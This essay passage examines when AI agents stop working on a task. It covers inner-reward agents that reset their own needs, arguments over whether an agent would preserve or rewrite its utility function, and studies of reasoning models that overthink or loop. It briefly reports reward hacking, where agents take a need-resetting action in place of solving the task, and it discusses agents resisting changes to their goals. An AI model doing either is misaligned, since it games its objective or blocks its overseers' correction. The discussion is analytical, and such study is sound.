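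A separate inner goal can also lead an agent away from the outer one. In another of Singh and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to open boxes to get food. The best reward function gave it some reward for opening them, which helped it learn where they were before any food was available. Other reward functions made it keep the boxes open even more of the time, but it didn't stop to eat.

The risk remains if the inner reward has an upper limit. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) examines agents with internal needs, which get a reward whenever a need falls. If the total need at time t is $D_t$, the rewards over an episode of T steps add up to

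$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T,$$

so no agent can collect more relief than the need it started with. The study gave the agents an action that resets their needs directly, and found that the limit does not prevent them from using it instead of solving the task. A machine with artificial boredom could have the same weakness. If it can switch off the feeling, it has no need to find anything more worthwhile to do.

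### Would an agent rewrite its own final goal?

Many writers on AI expect that an agent able to edit its own utility function would refuse to do so. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems will try to protect their utility functions from modification, and Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent never chooses to change its utility function if it evaluates every possible modification by its present utility function and modifies itself only when it expects a strict improvement. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine likewise judges any rewrite of its utility function by the present one.

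The assumption about evaluation is essential. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) compares three kinds of agent that can modify themselves.

- One kind judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then. It has an incentive to adopt a utility function that is easy to satisfy.
- Another kind doesn't foresee that its actions may change its own future choices, so it may modify itself by accident.
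- The third foresees the effects of a modification and judges them by its present utility function. It makes only modifications that are harmless by that standard.

Suppose the search agent can, before its first step, adopt a utility function that gives 1,000 units whatever happens. An agent of the first kind adopts it at once and never searches, because 1,000 is more than the 291 it expects from searching. An agent of the third kind sees that nobody would look for the answer after the change. Its present utility function gives that outcome 0, so it keeps its goal. The more realistic goals that Clark recommends raise the same difficulty, because a goal that is already satisfied beats every other if the new goal is the standard for judging the change.

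After 219 failures, an agent of the third kind can stop searching without deleting its goal. Deleting the goal would only remove the option of resuming later. If the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the price will fall to 0.1, that option is worth about 0.1 × 68, or 7 units, so the agent should keep the goal unless keeping it uses up more than that.

Limited computing resources can give an agent a reason to change its final goal. Bostrom points out that if part of a utility function takes a lot of memory or computation and is very unlikely ever to affect a decision, the agent has reason to delete that part. But this applies only to goals that have become almost irrelevant, and the agent uses its old utility function to decide on the deletion. An agent with plenty of memory would not need to delete anything, and would stop searching at the same step.

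Bostrom lists other exceptions unrelated to computing. For example, an agent might change its goals to become a more trustworthy partner, or because it has preferences about what its goals should be. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the general claim that agents tend to preserve their goals, and found that even agents with randomly chosen desires have some tendency to preserve them.

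### Arguments that goals can change rationally

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal is not irrational at any moment. Before it abandons the goal, it hasn't yet failed to do anything the goal requires. Afterwards, it no longer has the goal, so it isn't required to do anything to achieve it.

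If rationality demands only that agents take the necessary means to their current goals, the timing may matter as Southan and colleagues think. But an agent that maximizes expected utility has to meet a stricter demand. Before it acts, it compares the consequences of deleting its goal with those of its other possible actions, and in the example deletion is 7 units worse. Even if Southan and colleagues are right, they have shown only that an agent may abandon its goal without being irrational, while Clark needs to show that an agent must be able to abandon it.

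In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) expects a sufficiently general AI to revise its final goal. He gives two reasons, both based on how an agent's goal depends on its understanding of the world.

The first concerns what the goal means. Does an object count as a paperclip if the agent has used up all the paper, and everyone who might clip it, to make such objects? Totschnig argues that a more precise definition wouldn't settle all such questions, because technical terms depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. Someone who received instructions today that referred to phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed burning things release, would have to reinterpret the instructions or give them up.

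This can happen to mathematical goals too. Suppose somebody in 1900 had built a machine to prove as many theorems as possible in Gottlob Frege's logical system, which was meant to provide a foundation for arithmetic. Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the system soon afterwards, and a contradictory system proves every statement. The machine could then have printed any sentence and counted it as a theorem. Its designer would have wanted it to do something else.

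The machine's problem comes partly from limited computing power, because an agent that saw all the consequences of Frege's axioms would have known about the contradiction from the start. But the machine has found out that its instructions don't describe what anyone wanted, and it has to work out what to do instead, which is a different problem from being stuck in a search. A utility function defined in terms of Frege's theorems gives it no reason to do this, but one defined in terms of what its designer was trying to achieve might give it a reason without having to change.

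Totschnig's second reason is that a general AI would know that goals get their force from some further value, so it would adopt only goals that seem valid by the values it recognizes. He says that this should lead an AI to change its original goal whether values come from the objective world, from reason, from evolution or from the agent's own will.

Totschnig assumes here that understanding what makes a goal valid will motivate the agent to act on that understanding. Defenders of fixed goals can accept that an AI would know everything people believe about values but deny that this knowledge would give it any new motive. People who change their ideals after reflection are some evidence for Totschnig's view, but as he acknowledges, his opponents attribute such changes to the disorder of the human mind. The dispute is about what values are and how they motivate, not about time limits, prices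 or undecidable questions.

Changing a goal does stop one kind of endless activity. Suppose that an agent prefers studying knots to studying prime numbers, graphs to knots, and prime numbers to graphs. Whatever it is studying, it would rather study something else, so if it acts on each preference, it cycles through the three subjects forever and finishes nothing. To stop cycling, it has to give up one of the three preferences. But no utility function fits all three, because knots would need a higher utility than prime numbers, graphs a higher utility than knots, and prime numbers a higher utility than graphs. The agent therefore never had a fixed utility function, though it could acquire one by giving up a preference.

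### What counts as a fixed goal?

All of this assumes that we can tell whether an agent's utility function has changed. If a utility function may depend on the agent's whole history, including everything it does, we can't. Take any agent at all, and let π be the rule that determines what it does in every situation. Define

$$U_\pi(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in the history } h \text{ follows } \pi,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

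The agent maximizes this utility function just by behaving as it does. This is true of the agent that resumes at the lower price, the agent that never resumes, and a person who takes up a new religion every year.

In this sense every agent has a fixed goal, so Clark's claim that a mind with a fixed goal couldn't work would be trivially false. The mathematician who gets bored, his own example, would have a fixed goal and still work. The claim that fixed goals are harmless would be just as trivial. Either claim has content only if the utility function depends on a few things that we can name before we see what the agent does.

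We could propose that the search agent's utility is V if it finds the answer and 0 if it doesn't, minus a penalty for each step. If we know the agent's probabilities, we can estimate V closely from one observation. For example, if the agent continues after 218 failures at a penalty of 1 and stops after 219, V must be between 994 and 1,003 units. The proposal then predicts that if the penalty is 0.1, the agent will resume and stop after 457 or 458 failures in total. If it never resumes, or if it goes on to 600, the proposal is wrong. The function $U_\pi$ can be made to fit any of these results afterwards, so it doesn't predict which one will occur.

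A change in the agent's beliefs could still look like a change in its goal, because an agent that became certain that no answer exists would also not resume its search. We can tell the two apart by offering the agent a bet that someone else's computer will find the answer within the next 1,000 steps, with stakes the agent still cares about. An agent that still thinks there is a 10% chance that an answer exists should accept odds of 20 to 1. If it takes the bet but won't resume its own search at a price of 0.1, it still believes that an answer may exist but no longer wants to find it.

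## How do present AI systems decide when to stop?

Clark's argument is about machines, and the machines that now work on open mathematical problems are language models. These models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers, so the number of tokens it writes is a fair measure of how much it computes.

Nobody knows whether these models maximize a utility function, but developers do fix a training objective, the score they use to adjust the model. The model's parameters normally stay the same while it writes an answer, so it gives up on a question without anyone revising that objective. These systems can therefore show whether training or outside control can make a machine stop without a new objective, and how these methods fail. They can't confirm the theorem that an optimal agent stops with probability one,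 because nobody has shown that they are close to optimal.

### Markers, limits and outer programs

A language model can end its answer by producing an end marker, which is one of the possible next tokens it gives a probability to at each position. The model learns when to produce the marker from finished texts and from later training.

The marker may never come, even if it always has some chance of coming. If its probability is at least 0.1% at every position, the answer ends with probability one, after at most 1,000 tokens on average. But if its probability at the nth token is $1/(n+1)^2$, the probability that the answer never ends is

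$$\prod_{n=1}^{\infty}\left(1 - \frac{1}{(n+1)^2}\right) = \frac{1}{2}.$$

Developers rule this out with a fixed limit on length. Many also offer an effort setting that lets users ask for more or less reasoning.

An AI agent adds an outer loop, in which a program gives the model a task, carries out the actions the model specifies, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. Melo and colleagues point out that this loop may run forever even if each reply is certain to end, so it needs its own counter. The outer program can also restart the model or give it a different task.

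| Mechanism | Who sets it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| End marker | The model, through training | A learned stopping rule |
| Limit on length | Developer or user | An external timer |
| Effort setting | User | Like a price if training linked each level to a different length penalty; a timer if it only changes the limit |
| Length penalty in training | Developer | A price during training, a habit afterwards |
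| Outer program | Developer or user | A timer, unless it compares expected gains with the resources used |

Melo and colleagues also suggest a utility function in which the penalty for running past a deadline exceeds the highest reward the AI could ever receive, so no gain from further computing could outweigh it. They mention a gradual penalty too, which such a gain could outweigh. Both versions work only if the AI maximizes that utility function, whereas a counter in the outer program works whatever the AI is like.

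### What a length penalty teaches

Suppose that a developer scores each answer during training as

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - \lambda n & \text{if the answer is correct,}\\ -\lambda n & \text{if it is wrong,}\end{cases}$$

where n is the number of tokens and λ is 0.00005. Another 1,000 tokens lower the score by 0.05, so they are worth writing only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than five percentage points. This is the value of computation applied to a piece of text.

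The developer subtracts the penalty only during training. Afterwards the model keeps whatever behavior scored well, just as the program that stops after 219 failures doesn't contain the price its designer used to choose that number. If electricity becomes ten times as expensive, the model will write as much as before until somebody retrains it or turns down the effort setting.

The penalty can train a model to stop too early. Suppose a hard question needs 10,000 tokens of reasoning for a 40% chance of a correct answer. If the penalty for those tokens is 0.5, the expected score is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, while an immediate wrong guess scores about 0. Training will favour the guess, even if the model's users would pay for the 10,000 tokens.

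A developer might avoid this by subtracting the penalty only from correct answers. A wrong answer then scores 0 whether it took 100 tokens or 100,000, so computing longer doesn't lower the score on questions the model can't answer. And if every training question has an answer, replying "this question cannot be answered" always scores 0, while a guess occasionally scores 1. Such training never rewards the model for giving up on a hopeless question.

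A developer could also train the model to estimate how much further reasoning would improve its accuracy. The developer could interrupt it after every 1,000 tokens, demand an answer and record how often the answer is right. Suppose accuracy is 50%, 70%, 78% and 80% after one, two, three and four thousand tokens. If another thousand tokens is worthwhile only when it raises accuracy by at least five percentage points, the model should stop after three thousand. On an unanswerable question, accuracy would stay at zero and the model would learn to stop early. But an attempt to prove a theorem also scores zero until it succeeds, so the model needs some other sign that it is getting closer to a proof.

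### Questions with a piece missing

Some experiments have tested what models do when the best response is to stop. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) took 582 arithmetic questions and removed a necessary number from each. One altered question asks how many metres James runs if he runs three sprints three times a week, but doesn't give the length of a sprint. They counted the tokens in each response and used GPT-4o to judge whether the model had identified the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing information.

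These are the results for two ordinary language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and three reasoning models:

| Model | Tokens, original question | Tokens, altered question | Altered questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a question had no answer, even when that was obvious. On 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?", DeepSeek-R1 wrote 4,757 tokens on average and declined to answer only 6% of them. Another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, averaged 7,937 tokens and never declined.

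The models usually wrote down the reason to stop near the beginning of their responses. Fan and colleagues divided each response to the altered arithmetic questions into paragraphs and had GPT-4o check each paragraph three times for doubts about whether the question was solvable. DeepSeek-R1 expressed such a doubt in 95.5% of its responses, on average in the second paragraph. But its responses ran to 54 paragraphs, in which it kept rereading the question and guessing what the user had meant.

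This is a real example of a machine that detects a hopeless task and carries on, as Clark could have predicted. A halting test would not have helped, because the model already had the relevant information but did not reliably act on it. Fan and colleagues suspect that training penalized length too little, which fits the scoring problem above, but they did not retrain a model with a stronger length penalty to test this.

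They did show that a model can pick up this behavior from a few examples. They trained a small ordinary model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to the unanswerable formulas. It then wrote much longer responses to arithmetic questions, whether or not a number was missing, and declined fewer of the unanswerable ones.

Fan and colleagues conclude that non-reasoning models handle missing information better than reasoning models, but their figures are more mixed. The reasoning model o1 declined more of the altered arithmetic questions than GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5. It also declined 78% of the meaningless formulas, compared with 70% for GPT-4o and 20% for Gemini 1.5. So a model trained to write out long reasoning can also learn when to stop.

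A model that declines readily will also decline some questions it should answer. On a smaller set of competition problems, the ordinary model Gemma-2-27B declined 38.5% of the altered versions but also 11.5% of the originals, which did have answers. The reasoning model o3-mini declined none of the originals, but only 11.5% of the altered versions.

These models all date from early 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them. The figures show ways learned stopping can fail, but we can't use them to estimate how often the models of late 2026 fail.

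### Going round in circles

Reasoning models also fail in a way that fits the words "infinite loop" much better than a Goldbach search does. They sometimes write the same passage again and again. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) relates this to temperature, a setting that controls how much chance there is in the choice of the next token. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token. At temperature T, the chance of each token is proportional to

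$$p^{1/T},$$

where p is the probability the model originally gave it.

The study found that every model it tested looped at low temperatures. Within a model family, smaller models looped more. Models trained to imitate a stronger model looped far more than that model did. For most models, harder problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, led to more looping. In a simplified task, the study traced loops to small errors in the model's probabilities that recur from one step to the next. Always choosing the most probable token turns these errors into a cycle.

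An example shows why chance helps. Suppose that at the end of a repeated passage, the model gives probability 0.6 to a token that starts the passage again and 0.4 to one that leads elsewhere. At temperature 1, it gets out after 2.5 passes on average. At 0.2 it takes about 9, at 0.1 about 59, and at 0 it never gets out. (If repetition itself makes the first token more probable, as it may, escape takes longer.)

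Such loops are unrelated to undecidability. A model at temperature 0 whose input is limited to a fixed number of recent tokens is a deterministic machine with finite memory, so an outer program can detect the loop by comparing new text with earlier text. The program can then raise the temperature or restart the model on the same task.

### Stopping with a wrong proof

A model working on research mathematics can also stop too soon because its proof looks finished but contains an error. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* (2026) describes attempts at ten research problems in February 2026. OpenAI judged that at least five of the proofs had a high chance of being correct. It first thought the same of its proof for problem 2, but changed its mind after the official commentary and further analysis by others. Both the model and the people checking its work had stopped too early on that problem.

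In these attempts, the model did not decide alone when to stop, because OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that it retry an approach. The company was also training a model to think continuously for many hours, so it wanted longer runs, while Fan and colleagues wanted shorter ones. Both aims make sense, because another hour is worth much more on a research problem than on a question about James's sprints.

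A proof checker such as Lean gives a more reliable stopping signal than the model's own judgement. An outer program can return the work to the model until Lean accepts the proof. But like Tuisov's agent that needs a certificate, a system that may stop only when Lean accepts could run forever if no proof exists, so it also needs a time limit.

### Four thousand problems, one prompt each

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is the largest recent example of dividing computation among open problems. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, which fall into 372 families of results. Nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent.

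*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems with solutions or progress, 9.3% of the total. OpenAI classed about 234 of these (63%) as fully solved and reported special cases for another 27%. By 10 October it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Lean had checked complete proofs for 42% of the results.

One of the results is an undecidability theorem, which shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. The model could finish because it had to prove only one statement about the whole class of equations, and that statement has a finite proof. The proof is 62 pages long and relies on two other results in the release.

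People made the main decision about how to allocate computation. OpenAI's staff chose to give the model thousands of problems, and for nearly all the published papers they used one prompt and one agent. The model did not rank the problems or shift time to the more promising ones. Two results fell outside the standard procedure, one on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and one on a case of the Hodge conjecture. Leech and colleagues infer that the first took far more computation than the rest.

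According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. This average excludes the roughly 3,600 problems on which the model produced no result. The announcement doesn't mention a time limit for each problem or who set one. The failed attempts may have ended because the model gave up, produced a wrong proof, or reached a time limit, so the announcement doesn't establish how the model decides when to stop.

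Failed attempts also add to the computing used per result. If each one took three hours, as the successful attempts did, OpenAI used about 32 hours per result. Failed searches usually last longer, since they run until something stops them. In the main example, a failed search takes 219 steps and a successful one about 73. If the failures here also took three times as long, the figure would be about 91 hours. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing for one result at $100 to $1,000. If failures took as long as successes, including them raises this to about $1,100 to $11,000.

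Whether a second prompt would have been worthwhile depends on why the first one failed. Here are two ways to get a success rate of 9.3%:

- Half of the problems are within the model's reach, and each attempt at one of these succeeds 18.6% of the time. After one failure, a second attempt has an 8.3% chance of success, almost as good as the first.
- Only a tenth are within reach, but the model solves those 93% of the time. After one failure, a second attempt has a 0.7% chance.

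In the first case OpenAI should try the whole list again, and in the second it should find new problems or wait for a better model. Retrying a random sample of the failures would show which case is closer to the truth.

### Moving ten thousand agents

OpenAI had used a very different allocation a month earlier. According to its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), on 1 September staff set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize, and on some other problems. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations for the motion of a fluid can break down, with speeds growing without bound in a finite time. Staff gave some groups the versions that would show the motion always stays smooth and other groups the versions that would show a breakdown, so that a fruitless search for one answer could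 not delay the search for the other.

In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI's staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem, so they moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the new result to work from. Later they used another AI system, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down.

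The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem, out of 300 billion on all the problems. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result in the October release took 1 to 20 million tokens, so the Navier–Stokes proof took at least 6,500 times as many. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

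The staff's decision follows the same logic as extending the search after finding a lemma in the main example. Here, new evidence on one problem also made it worth leaving the others. OpenAI does not report that anyone calculated these values, and people made the decision, so it is not evidence that the model can manage its own time this way.

The agents that moved left their old problems because staff gave them new prompts, not because they were bored. Clark might call this a change of goal, and each of these agents did get a new task. But the staff still wanted solutions to the other Millennium problems, and could send the agents back to them as soon as the work on Navier–Stokes was finished.
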